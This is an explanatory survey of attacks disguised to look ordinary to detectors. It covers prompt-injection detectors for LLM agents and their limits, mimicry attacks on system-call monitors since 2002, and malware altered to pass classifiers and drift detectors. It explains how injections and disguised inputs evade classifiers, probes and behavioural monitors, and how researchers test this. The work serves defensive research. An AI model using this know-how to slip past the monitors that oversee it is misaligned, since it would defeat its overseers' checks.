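# Adversarial content made to look ordinary to AI agent safeguards

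## What detectors look for and why ordinary-looking attacks are hard to catch

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a browser, an email account or a file system. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) distinguishes agents from plain chatbots by their ability to keep state over many turns, plan a series of steps and change things outside the conversation. An attacker who gets control of an agent gets those abilities too.

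An agent works in a loop. The user states a task, the agent calls a tool, and the surrounding software adds the result (the tool output) to the model's context, which is the text the model works from. The model then picks its next step. A tool output may be a web page, an email, a file or a database record, and very often a stranger wrote part of it. The model receives the stranger's words and the user's request as one stretch of text, with no reliable marker of which parts are instructions and which are data.

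Indirect prompt injection exploits that gap by placing text in material an agent will read, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated it on Bing's chat assistant and other systems. The paper compared processing retrieved text to running untrusted code. The text can be on a public web page that a search retrieves, or in an email that an assistant reads automatically, so the attacker needs no access to the victim's computer or to the model. The harms listed in the paper include data theft, fraud, false summaries and messages that spread from one user's assistant to the next.

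Model developers train their systems to ignore such text, with partial success. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan in which attacks succeeded against all 13 frontier models, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5% over 272,000 attacks. Companies therefore add other safeguards. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* lists automated monitoring alongside model training, sandboxing and requests for the user's confirmation. Monitoring needs a detector, meaning any component that scores content or behaviour and flags suspected attacks.

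### Where a detector can sit

Most released detectors sit between the tool and the agent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a small classifier screens every tool output before it enters the context. If the classifier flags an output, the software either drops it or stops the task and asks a human. This takes little compute and needs no change to the agent or the model, but the classifier has little information to work with. Only one of the fifteen released detectors Liu tested could take the user's request as an input. An email asking its reader to forward a file may be routine or hostile, depending on what the user wanted, and the email's text alone may not show which.

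A detector can also read the model's internal state. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes in the numerical values a model computes while processing text. According to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), Anthropic runs probes on tool outputs across many of its products. Building a probe requires access to these values, which customers who rent a model over the internet generally lack.

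The remaining place to look is the agent's behaviour. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, argue that an attacker can use a hijacked agent only through its tools, which should leave evidence in the log of calls. One monitor they tested, AlignmentCheck, uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal the user never set. AlignmentCheck never reads the injected text, so the wording of that text cannot fool it directly. But some attacks produce no odd action. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, give the example of a hotel listing with an instruction to always recommend that hotel. An agent that follows the instruction still searches for hotels and recommends one, as the user asked.

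Chu offers a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent has no power to detect an attack confined to another. But a successful injection usually crosses layers, entering as text, changing the model's computation and coming out as an action or an answer, so a defender has more than one chance to notice it.

### Novelty detectors and trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of both attacks and harmless content. It works best on inputs like those it trained on, and the resemblance may need to be surprisingly close. Liu compared detectors with their thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless items. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a test collection of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's published training data contains more than a thousand BIPIA inputs. It also contains 53 of the 62 attack instructions from a third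 collection, InjecAgent, but as short standalone prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside realistic tool outputs, PIGuard did no better on the instructions it had trained on, catching 52.1% of the outputs that contained them and 55.8% of the outputs that contained unfamiliar ones.

A novelty detector, also called an anomaly detector, uses no examples of attacks. It learns what normal data look like and flags whatever differs, so it might catch an attack that nobody has invented yet. However, "differs" is hard to define. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) describes the task as splitting all possible inputs into regular points and outliers, so that the regular points hold most of the probability, say 95%. Infinitely many splits satisfy this. A common choice is to flag points where the probability density is low, meaning that few normal examples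 fall nearby. But Le Lan and Dinh proved that density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. The same data can be re-described, without losing information, so that every point has equal density or so that the ranking from most to least normal reverses. Even a perfect statistical model of normal data therefore doesn't determine what counts as strange, and the designer has to decide that by choosing what to measure.

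Whether an input is "in-distribution", or statistically similar to the ordinary data a detector was built on, depends on which features the detector measures. Suppose an email reads like every other invoice but names a bank account the user has never paid. It is in-distribution for a detector that measures vocabulary but not for one that compares payees with the user's history. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a genuine injection, embedded in a document and worded to sound harmless, that three released classifiers scored at only 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifiers mainly detected harmful content, and the text contained none.

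A trained classifier flags inputs that resemble known attacks, and a novelty detector flags inputs that differ from normal data, so looking ordinary helps an attacker evade both. The first mimicry attack, from 2002, used this idea to disguise an intrusion as a program's normal activity. The most similar modern attack is the camouflaged injection, which imitates the vocabulary and style of the document that contains it.

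### Detection rate, false-positive rate and AUROC

A detector typically gives each item a score, and its operator picks a threshold above which items count as attacks. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless item, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It can mislead because an operator runs a detector at a single threshold and usually needs few false alarms. When Liu gave the detector Sheltron the user's request as extra input, its AUROC on AgentDojo rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell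 from 20.1% to 9.0%.

False positives disrupt agents more than the per-output rate suggests, because one task may involve many tool outputs and a single flag can stop the task. Liu measured this by replaying the correct tool calls for each benchmark task with no attacker present, so every output was harmless. At their default thresholds, the fifteen detectors had false-positive rates from zero to over 90%. ProtectAI's second model flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, enough to stop 69.1% of the tasks. PIGuard gave its top score, 1.00, to a message confirming a password change. Shire and Kim (2026) found a similar gap in *PIDS-Bench*, where a detector that looked nearly perfect on data resembling its training set flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security-related subjects.

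### A limit that applies to every detector

Better engineering could fix many of these failures, but it can't remove a limit that follows from the definition of total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

Let P be the distribution of harmless items and Q the distribution of attacks, both described in the features the detector measures. Take any set A of possible items, and compare the share of harmless items that fall in A with the share of attacks that do. The total variation distance is the largest gap that any choice of A can produce:

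TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

Now let A be the set of items that a particular detector flags. Then Q(A) is its detection rate and P(A) its false-positive rate. The gap between them cannot exceed the largest possible gap, so

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

If the total variation distance (TV) is 0.05 and the operator tolerates a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector catches at most 6% of attacks. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, works through the same figures for software meant to detect AI-written student essays, where the bound has been discussed most. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) gives the corresponding upper limit on AUROC, 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, and shows that a detector can reach it exactly for some pairs of distributions.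 At a distance of 0.05, the limit is about 0.55, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

A detector's best possible accuracy also depends on which features it measures, because discarding information can shrink the distance between two distributions but never enlarge it. A detector that measures only word frequencies is limited by how much those frequencies differ between ordinary and adversarial items, however much the items differ in other ways. Adding the user's request, the sender's identity or the agent's next action can raise that limit. Garland similarly argues that universities would do better to collect drafts or hold oral examinations than to buy another text detector.

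### What the limit leaves open

The inequality describes what follows if the distance is small, but whether an attacker can make it small is an empirical question, and there are reasons to doubt that it is always possible. To work, an injection must convey an instruction to the model and get the agent to do something the attacker wants, which harmless documents mostly don't do. These requirements may keep an attack away from normal data however well it is written. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks in 2024 rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing out an authentication code. The attacker may also have only a rough idea of what normal data looks like. In the tests in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), for example, the adversary had no access to the harmless examples the detector used as its reference.

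A detector's failure is also weak evidence that the distance is small, because the detector may just be poor. Garland notes that success does set a minimum distance. If a classifier is right 80% of the time on an even mix of two classes, the distance between them is at least 0.6. In Liu's results, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the undisguised AgentDojo injections, while another detector, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of them at the same false-positive rate. The distance in the second detector's features must then be at least 0.81.

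The bound also applies to one item at a time. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that even a small distance becomes detectable with many independent samples from the same source. If single items differ by a distance δ, batches of n items differ by at least 1 − 2exp(−nδ²/2). With δ at 0.05, batches of about 2,400 items differ by at least 0.9. This could help a mail provider that watches one sender's traffic over months, but it does little for an agent that acts on a single hostile email.

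### Why rare attacks make alarms unreliable

Because attacks are rare compared with harmless traffic, even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than true ones. Axelsson (1999) made this argument for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* and concluded that false alarms limit a detection system more than missed intrusions do.

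Suppose an agent service handles one million tool outputs, 1,000 of which carry attacks, and runs a detector with a 1% false-positive rate. The table compares the results when the detector catches 95% of the attacks with the results when it catches only 10%, as might happen if the attacks are disguised.

| | 95% detection | 10% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 950 | 100 |
| Attacks missed | 50 | 900 |
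| Harmless outputs flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 9% | about 1% |

Even the good detector is wrong in ten alarms out of eleven. When the attacks are disguised, the total number of alarms falls only from 10,940 to 10,090, so an operator who watches only the volume of alarms could easily fail to notice. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to just under 0.1% at 95% detection, or to 0.01% at 10% detection.

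Precision is the share of alarms that are real. If π is the proportion of items that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then precision is πD / (πD + (1 − π)F). AUROC does not depend on π, so a detector can have a good AUROC even when most of its alarms are false. Abbasi and colleagues measured one such case among detectors that read records of agents' tool calls. With attacks in 2% of sessions, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied the share.

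Attacks may be rarer than the one in a thousand assumed above. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight in a million. At that rate, fewer than one in a thousand of the 95% detector's alarms would be correct. The comparison is loose because the search relied on known phrases and would have missed well-disguised injections. An attacker may also target a particular inbox, where the proportion could be far higher.

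### Static tests, adaptive tests and what the attacker knows

A static test evaluates a detector on a fixed set of known attacks, while an adaptive test lets the attacker change the attack in response to the defence. Shire and Kim's benchmark is strictly static because its attacker draws from six set strategies and gets no feedback from the detector. Liu's is static too, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds on what a determined attacker would face. Adaptive tests take more work and remain uncommon. Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited included adaptive attackers.

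A result also depends on what the attacker can learn. An attacker with full access can use the detector's internal parameters to calculate how a change in the text will move the score. An attacker with only query access can submit items and observe the verdicts. An attacker with no access has to guess, or practise on another detector and hope the attack also works on the target. Some cases fall in between, such as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, where the attacker observed how the target model behaved but never received a detector score. Full access is plausible because anyone who accepts the licence terms can download the detectors that Liu tested, though the attacker would still have to know which one a company runs.

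Much of the evidence on agents comes from AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The first version had 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file. Pairing each task with the attacker goals for its setting gave 629 security cases, and later versions have 949. The agent calls working tools on simulated accounts, and code then checks the state of those accounts. The designers did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They report the share of user tasks solved without an attack (benign utility), the share solved under attack, and the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met (attack success rate).

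AgentDojo can also be used to test how much an attacker's knowledge matters. Against GPT-4o, a generic injection succeeded in 45.8% of cases. Knowing the names of the user and the model raised this only to 47.7%, while guessing the user's name wrongly cut it to 23.2%. Adding a detector reduced the success rate of the designers' strongest attack to 8%, but false alarms stopped many legitimate tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate run in which the detector cut benign utility from 83% to 41%.

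The original attacks are now less useful for comparing defences, because some recent models mostly resist them without any defence. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tried AgentDojo's standard attack on two current models in the banking setting, and it never succeeded against the undefended models, though there were only 20 cases per condition. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that the static attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against a recent model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Adding PIGuard lowered that rate to zero but reduced benign utility by 35 points. An adaptive attack still succeeded 8.2% of the time overall, more often than the static attack had against the undefended model.

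Bhagwatkar and colleagues found flaws in the benchmark. Some injections overwrote information the task required, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent failed whether or not it obeyed the attacker. They also showed that the choice of test can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Their own defence, a language model that rewrites each tool output to remove suspicious instructions, blocked every fixed attack. When they escalated to deceptive templates and then to an attacker that learned from the defence's responses, 30% of attacks on the Slack tasks succeeded. The same escalation raised the success rate against PromptArmor, a rival defence, from 8% to 75.5%.

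## Disguised intrusions against a system-call monitor, 2002

The attack that gave mimicry its name targeted pH (short for "process homeostasis"), a novelty detector for ordinary computer programs. A program must ask the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network, and each such request is a system call. The monitor watched these calls much as some later monitors watch an AI agent's tool calls. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) asked whether an intruder who knew how pH worked could do harm using only call sequences that pH accepted as normal.

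### How pH learned normal behaviour

pH came from researchers at the University of New Mexico who modelled computer defences on the immune system. Somayaji and Forrest (2000) introduced it in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*. The group monitored what programs did, rather than the input they received, because they thought behaviour was harder to forge than data, as Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008) recalled in *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*. Server programs suit this approach because they repeat a small number of tasks, so a record of their calls soon stops growing.

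During training, pH recorded every run of six consecutive calls that a program made in normal use. It then checked each new run of six against this record and counted a mismatch if the run was missing. To save space, pH stored pairs of calls with the distance between them, which made it somewhat more permissive. It delayed each call, doubling the delay for every mismatch among the last 128 calls. An isolated mismatch caused a pause too short to notice, while the cluster of mismatches typical of an attack could stall a program for hours or days.

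The database held only the names and order of the calls. Its designers left out the arguments, such as which file to open, to keep pH fast enough to watch every program in real time. pH therefore could not distinguish a request to open a harmless file from a request to open the system's password file.

### The overlap test

Wagner and Soto assumed an attacker who knows the monitor's algorithm, can roughly predict its database and can take control of a program without making a system call. The last assumption is often realistic because many break-ins only change which code runs next, which leaves the monitor nothing to detect until the intruder starts using the captured program.

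The question then comes down to two sets. Let A be the set of call sequences that the monitor accepts without an alarm, and M the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. An undetected attack exists exactly when the two overlap:

A ∩ M ≠ ∅

Wagner and Soto called an attack in the overlap a mimicry attack, extending the immune-system analogy to an invader that the body recognises as "self". Because pH checks each call against only the previous five, a computer can model it as a finite-state machine and search for an overlap. In their experiments the search took less than a second.

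The test is harder on a defender than the total variation bound, which limits the share of attacks a detector can catch on average. Here an attacker needs only one sequence in the overlap, provided they can find it. But an overlap does not show that attacks and normal behaviour are indistinguishable, because A usually contains sequences that the program never produces. Suppose a monitor stores runs of two calls instead of six, and has recorded only the sequences v-x-y and w-x-z. It will accept v-x-z because it has stored both v-x and x-z, even though the program has never produced that sequence. A monitor that stored longer runs would catch the difference.

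Inoue and Somayaji (2006) argue more generally, in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, that any practical monitor observes only a few features of a running program, so each pattern it accepts matches many possible states of the machine. Mimicry is possible whenever some of those states are unsafe.

### The experiment

Wagner and Soto looked at several monitors but could obtain working source code only for pH. They installed it on a fresh copy of Red Hat Linux 5.0 and trained it on WU-FTPD, a common file-transfer (FTP) server, using hundreds of large downloads over two days. They then chose a published exploit for the server more or less at random, and pH detected it.

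They first searched for a variant of the exploit that pH would accept, and found none. Three of the calls the exploit needed never occurred in the server's normal use, so any version containing them would cause mismatches.

Wagner and Soto then changed the exploit's goal from opening an interactive session on the server to creating a hidden administrator account. They reasoned that this might serve an intruder equally well, and it did not require the three missing calls. After a few hours of work with their search program, they had a sequence that would create the account with no mismatches. pH tolerated occasional mismatches to limit false alarms, but the sequence did not rely on that tolerance, so a stricter alarm threshold would not have caught it.

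Both searches used the same monitor and differed only in M. An empty overlap therefore shows protection only against the goal the tester wrote down. To claim more, a defender would have to list every outcome an attacker might settle for.

### What the experiment left open

Wagner and Soto never ran the disguised attack. They checked the sequence against the database with stide, a related program that stores whole runs of calls and is therefore stricter than pH, and stide found no mismatches. They acknowledged that they had tried only one exploit on one program, with one monitor and one operating system in its default configuration. They thought this showed that the risk existed, but not how large it was. They had not measured how much skill the attack required, or how accurately an outsider could predict the database on a target machine.

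Wagner and Soto trained pH only on downloads, but more varied training could only have added runs to the database, so pH would still have accepted the sequence on their machine. The more serious doubt is whether the same sequence would pass on another machine. Wagner and Soto expected databases to be similar wherever the operating system and configuration matched, but Forrest and colleagues reported more variety. On three machines with the same version of the operating system, the same programs differed in 22% to 25% of their stored pairs, on average. For a printing program used at both MIT and the University of New Mexico, only 29% of the runs in the MIT profile also appeared in the New Mexico profile.

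These differences matter because a disguised sequence causes a mismatch wherever the target's database lacks one of the sequence's runs, and the sequences can be long. Wagner and Soto's example used 128 extra calls to hide eight, by Forrest and colleagues' count. An intruder may not have room to insert that much code. Still, Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had thoroughly investigated how much this diversity protects systems in practice. They also acknowledged that an attacker who can corrupt a program's memory can evade virtually any system-call monitor, if the monitor is the only defence.

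Wagner and Soto advised designers to make the model of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible, so that fewer attacks could pass as normal. They suggested recording each system call's arguments, whether the call failed, and with what error. They also wanted every proposal for a new monitor to include an analysis of how an attacker might evade it.

### Monitors that examine arguments

Mutz, Valeur and colleagues (2006), in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, built a monitor that looked only at the arguments of system calls and ignored their order. For each kind of call a program makes, it learned features such as the usual length of a file name, the mix of characters in it and the set of user identities the program normally assumes. For example, if a web server had only switched to a user with limited privileges before, a switch to the administrator's identity would stand out. A statistical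 model then combined the scores for each feature into a probability that the call was anomalous.

They compared it with four monitors that used only the system calls, using recordings that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory made in 1999 to evaluate intrusion detectors. The recordings included 25 attacks that leave traces in system calls.

| Monitor | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of calls, as in the design behind pH | 3 | 208 |
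| Unordered groups of calls | 3 | 116 |
| Nearest-neighbour comparison | 2 | 179 |
| Clustering | 12 | 158 |
| Arguments (Mutz and colleagues) | 0 | 39 |

The monitor raised 39 false alarms in about 127,000 calls, and 15 more over five days on the group's own email server. These are good results, but the test was static, and nobody had disguised the 25 attacks to evade any of the monitors.

Mutz and colleagues also tested an exploit for the same flaw in the same FTP server as in the 2002 case. Their monitor flagged 86 of its calls. They argued that it would flag the same calls in a disguised version, because it evaluates each call separately, regardless of the ordinary calls around it. They did not run a disguised version, and their argument does not fully cover the one Wagner and Soto found. Of the 86 anomalies, 84 were in calls that start a new program. Wagner and Soto's final sequence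 avoided such calls, which were one of the three kinds missing from the server's normal use in 2002. The monitor would have had to detect an anomaly in the remaining calls. It might well have done so, since creating a hidden account means changing a file that an FTP server has little reason to change.

The monitor built by Mutz and colleagues relies on attacks using arguments that differ substantially from normal ones. They accepted that an attacker might imitate normal arguments too, and did not claim that the monitor was immune to mimicry.

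### Monitors that check the call stack

Other researchers added information about where in a program each system call came from. A running program keeps a call stack, a list of the functions in progress and the place in the code to which each will return. A monitor that reads this list can tell apart identical system calls made by different parts of the program, so it can reject some of the spliced-together sequences that a simpler monitor accepts.

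Gao, Reiter and Song (2004), in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, measured how much this helps. They trained monitors of several designs on two FTP servers and two versions of the Apache web server, with four to nine million calls per program. They then searched exhaustively for the shortest undetected sequence that would create a hidden administrator account, much the same goal as in 2002. This test was more demanding than replaying known attacks because it gave the attacker complete knowledge of each monitor's model.

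Checking the call stack made mimicry harder on all four programs and sometimes impossible. On one version of Apache, a monitor that checked the stack and stored one previous call still accepted an attack sequence of 28 calls. When the monitor stored two or more, no attack sequence could evade it. Attackers could still evade a monitor that stored the same number of calls but recorded only the location of each call, not the rest of the stack. Reading the stack slowed a large computing job by less than 6%, and Gao and colleagues recommended that monitors always do it.

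"Impossible" has a limited meaning here because the study searched for attacks with only one goal and assumed that each monitor had seen all of a program's normal behaviour in training. The 2002 experiment had shown that a search that finds nothing for one goal can succeed for another. Because of the training assumption, Gao and colleagues did not measure how many false alarms the stricter designs would raise.

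An intruder can also forge the stack information, because it sits in the memory of the program that the intruder controls. Gao and colleagues demonstrated this on a small test program. In *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*, Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues (2005) used three small sample programs to show that they could evade two monitors that check the origin of calls or the call stack, and their analysis of three real servers suggested that the weakness is general. *A practical mimicry attack against powerful system-call monitors* (Parampalli, Sekar and Johnson, 2008) describes a more practical, though less powerful, kind of mimicry. Checking the stack therefore made attacks harder but did not make the monitor secure against an intruder already inside the program.

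### The cost of a more precise model

Inoue and Somayaji thought the field had become too concerned with mimicry. Somayaji had helped design pH. Each feature added to a monitor increases the number of patterns it has to learn, so it needs more training and is more likely to raise an alarm when people legitimately change how they use a program. Some designers avoided this by deriving the model from the program's code instead of its observed behaviour. That removes false alarms, but the monitor then accepts everything the code can do, including dangerous features that nobody normally uses.

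Inoue and Somayaji supported this with the attacks from the New Mexico group's original 1996 study. They judged that only one could reasonably have been disguised by mimicry, because most of the others exploited mistakes or forgotten features already in the software. A monitor trained on observed behaviour could catch those attacks because they made programs do unusual things, but a monitor derived from the code would have missed them.

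Their claim about false alarms is less well supported. It rests on a rough comparison of published results, and the Lincoln Laboratory data are evidence against it: the argument monitor raised 39 false alarms, compared with 208 for the monitor based on runs of calls. Extra information can evidently reduce both missed attacks and false alarms if it describes something that stays stable in normal use and changes in an attack.

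Inoue and Somayaji proposed combining several simple profiles, each based on a different feature and tuned to raise few false alarms. Mutz and colleagues similarly suggested pairing their monitor with one that checks the order of calls, so that an attacker would have to satisfy both. This leaves fewer sequences that an attacker can use, but the pair also raises both monitors' false alarms. According to Forrest and colleagues, one research system that combined call order with arguments detected more attacks but ran four to ten times slower than with call order alone. Sana Security's Primary Response, a commercial descendant of pH, put a separate layer in front of the monitor to stop intruders from inserting their own code.

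## Malware altered to pass both a classifier and a drift detector

Pairing two detectors helps only if a disguise that works on one tends to fail on the other. Researchers have tested this on malware. A company may screen for malware with both a trained classifier and a drift detector, which flags unfamiliar files.

Disguising malware has stricter requirements than disguising images, which most research on fooling classifiers uses. Changing the pixels of a photograph always produces another image, as *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) points out, but an altered malicious program must still run and do harm. Park (2020), in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, found that many published attacks stop at a feature vector, the list of numbers a classifier takes as input, and never produce a file that could run.

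### From PDF keywords to working Android apps

Removing an embedded object from a PDF can corrupt the file, but adding one is easy. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues tested classifiers that counted the keywords in a PDF's structure. The researchers allowed the attacker only to add keywords, and set the threshold to flag 0.5% of harmless files. A linear classifier, which multiplies each count by a fixed weight and adds up the results, missed nearly every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. An attacker with only 100 sample files and the classifier's verdicts on them did almost as well as one with full access.

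Biggio and colleagues also tried a version of the attack that made malicious files more like real harmless ones, and named it after mimicry attacks in intrusion detection. This made the linear classifier harder to evade, because resembling real files took more additions, but it often helped against more complex classifiers, including neural networks. Training data leave large regions of feature space empty, and a classifier's scores there are close to arbitrary. In those regions, a file may pass without resembling anything harmless, or the attacker may get stuck.

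They suggested accepting only files that lie close to known harmless ones. Attackers would then have to imitate harmless files, which may be impossible for a file that must carry a working exploit. They expected this approach to produce more false positives.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out what a realistic attack requires. They gave four conditions:

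- **Available transformations:** the attacker must have a way to make the change, which for software often means adding code but not removing it.
- **Preserved semantics:** the altered program must still do what the original did.
- **Plausibility:** a person who inspects the result should take it for a real program.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** the disguise must survive ordinary processing, such as a tool that strips out unused code.

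Meeting these conditions usually changes more than the attacker intended. Code added for one harmless-looking feature brings its own dependencies, and these "side-effect features" may raise or lower the classifier's score.

They then showed that an attacker could meet all four conditions at scale. They took about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018 and added code from harmless apps to malicious ones. The targets were DREBIN, a linear classifier, and Sec-SVM, a version of it hardened by spreading the weight over more features. The attacker had full knowledge of both. Except for apps on which the rewriting tool crashed, every altered app passed as harmless, usually after less than two minutes of rewriting. The researchers checked in an emulator that the altered apps still ran, but could not confirm that every function still worked. Hardening made the attacker change more features, but the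 extra changes took little effort. Even without an attack, Sec-SVM caught fewer of the 5,952 malicious test apps than DREBIN did (4,108 compared with 5,330).

Pierazzi and colleagues also proved that a malware file can be disguised and still work only if some permitted change to its feature vector would fool the classifier. Such a change does not guarantee a working file, because the altered vector may not match any program that anyone can build. Tests that alter only feature vectors may therefore overstate the danger.

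### CADE: distance from the centre of a class

Malware and harmless software both change over time, so a classifier trained on last year's files gradually becomes less accurate. Researchers call this concept drift. A drift detector looks for files unlike those the classifier trained on, so that analysts can examine them or add them to the next round of training. It is a novelty detector that usually compares a new file with several known classes instead of a single idea of normal. It also provides something like the enclosure that Biggio and colleagues wanted.

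Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, asked whether altered malware could pass both a classifier and a drift detector. They knew of no earlier attack on malware drift detectors. They tested two detectors, CADE and Transcendent, which define "unfamiliar" differently.

*CADE*, by another group (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021), uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each file's features into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the features from them. Those numbers place the file at a point in a learned space. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and it also pulls files of the same class together in that space and pushes different classes apart.

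CADE then finds the centre of each class, which is the average position of its training files, and the distance of every training file from that centre. Some classes are tighter than others, so CADE judges a new file's distance against the usual spread. For class i, let d be the new file's distance from the centre and m the median distance of the training files. The score is

A_i = |d − m| / MAD_i

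where MAD_i, the median absolute deviation, is a constant b times the median of |d_j − m| over the training files j in the class. CADE takes the lowest score over all classes, and flags the file if that score exceeds 3.5.

Suppose harmless files lie a median distance of 2.0 from their centre, and typically differ from that median by 0.4. With b at 1.48, a common choice in statistics, the MAD is 0.59. A new file at distance 5.0 scores 3.0 / 0.59, or about 5.1. If it scores 8 for the malware class, CADE uses the lower score, 5.1, and flags the file. A file at distance 2.5 scores 0.8 and passes. Because only the lowest score counts, CADE treats a malicious file that lands among the harmless ones as familiar, even though it is in the wrong class.

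Yang, Lie and Papernot print a different denominator, b times the median distance itself. In the example, that would cut the first file's score from 5.1 to about 1.0. Their experiments ranked files instead of applying the 3.5 threshold, so a change of scale alone would not affect the results. However, the two formulas can rank files differently when classes differ in spread.

CADE's designers ran a static test in which they left one malware family or type of network attack out of training and checked whether CADE singled it out. CADE's average F1 score was 0.96 on both Android malware and network traffic, while Transcend, the forerunner of Transcendent, scored 0.80 and 0.65. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, and a perfect score is 1.

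### Transcendent: how many known files are at least as atypical

*Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) introduces Transcendent, a faster and better-grounded version of Transcend. Transcendent borrows from conformal prediction, a statistical method that judges a new example by comparing it with past ones.

The operator chooses a measure of how atypical a file is for a class. Transcendent applies the measure to the new file and to the known members of the class. The p-value is the share of known members that are at least as atypical as the new file. If 320 of 1,000 known harmless files are at least as atypical, the p-value for the harmless class is 0.32. A value near zero means almost every known member fits the class better than the new file.

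Credibility is the p-value for the class the classifier predicted. Confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class. In an example from Barbero and colleagues, a file has p-values of 0.32 for one class and 0.08 for the other. If the classifier predicts the first class, credibility is 0.32 and confidence is 0.92. The prediction is clear, but the file is not very typical of its class. Yang, Lie and Papernot multiplied credibility by confidence, which gives 0.29 in this example, and treated the files with the lowest products as the most unfamiliar.

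The result depends heavily on the chosen measure. In the tests, a file counted as more typical of a class the further it lay on that class's side of the decision boundary, which separates files classified as harmless from those classified as malicious.

### The joint test

The researchers used two collections of real software. Bodmas describes Windows programs with 2,381 numerical features, and Androzoo describes Android apps with 16,978 features that record whether a component is present. For each collection, they trained a small neural network as the classifier, using Bodmas files up to September 2019 and Androzoo files from 2019.

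The attacker did not have the defender's models, but knew 10% of the harmless files and 10% of the malware in the training data. The attacker used these files to build substitute models, then used those models to plan the changes. The same set of changes had to work for all the malware. The attacker could increase a feature's value but not decrease it. On Bodmas, the attacker could change only 17 features, because altering the others might break the file. On Androzoo, the researchers assumed that an attacker could add any component.

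A human analyst inspected the 500 most unfamiliar files of a later month and blocked any malware among them. To succeed, an altered sample had to be classified as harmless and look more familiar than the 500th file on that list. The 500 files were a large share of that month's total, about 8% for Bodmas and 12% for Androzoo, and inspecting fewer would have made the attack easier.

Larger changes made the classifier easier to fool. On Bodmas, where the researchers scaled each feature from 0 to 1, the success rate against the classifier alone rose from 77.7% with a change limit of 0.25 to 97.6% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.75. On Androzoo, it rose from 72.1% with 50 added components to 98.9% with 500.

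An attacker's success against the classifier and CADE together could fall as large changes grew larger. The extreme feature values formed combinations that were absent from the autoencoder's training data, so it placed those files far from the centre of the harmless class, and CADE ranked them among the most unfamiliar. Success fell faster when the attacker had planned the changes using only a substitute classifier, which provides no information about the distance from that centre. On Androzoo, though, joint success could drop when the attacker went from 50 added components to 100, then recover when the attacker had more components to choose from.

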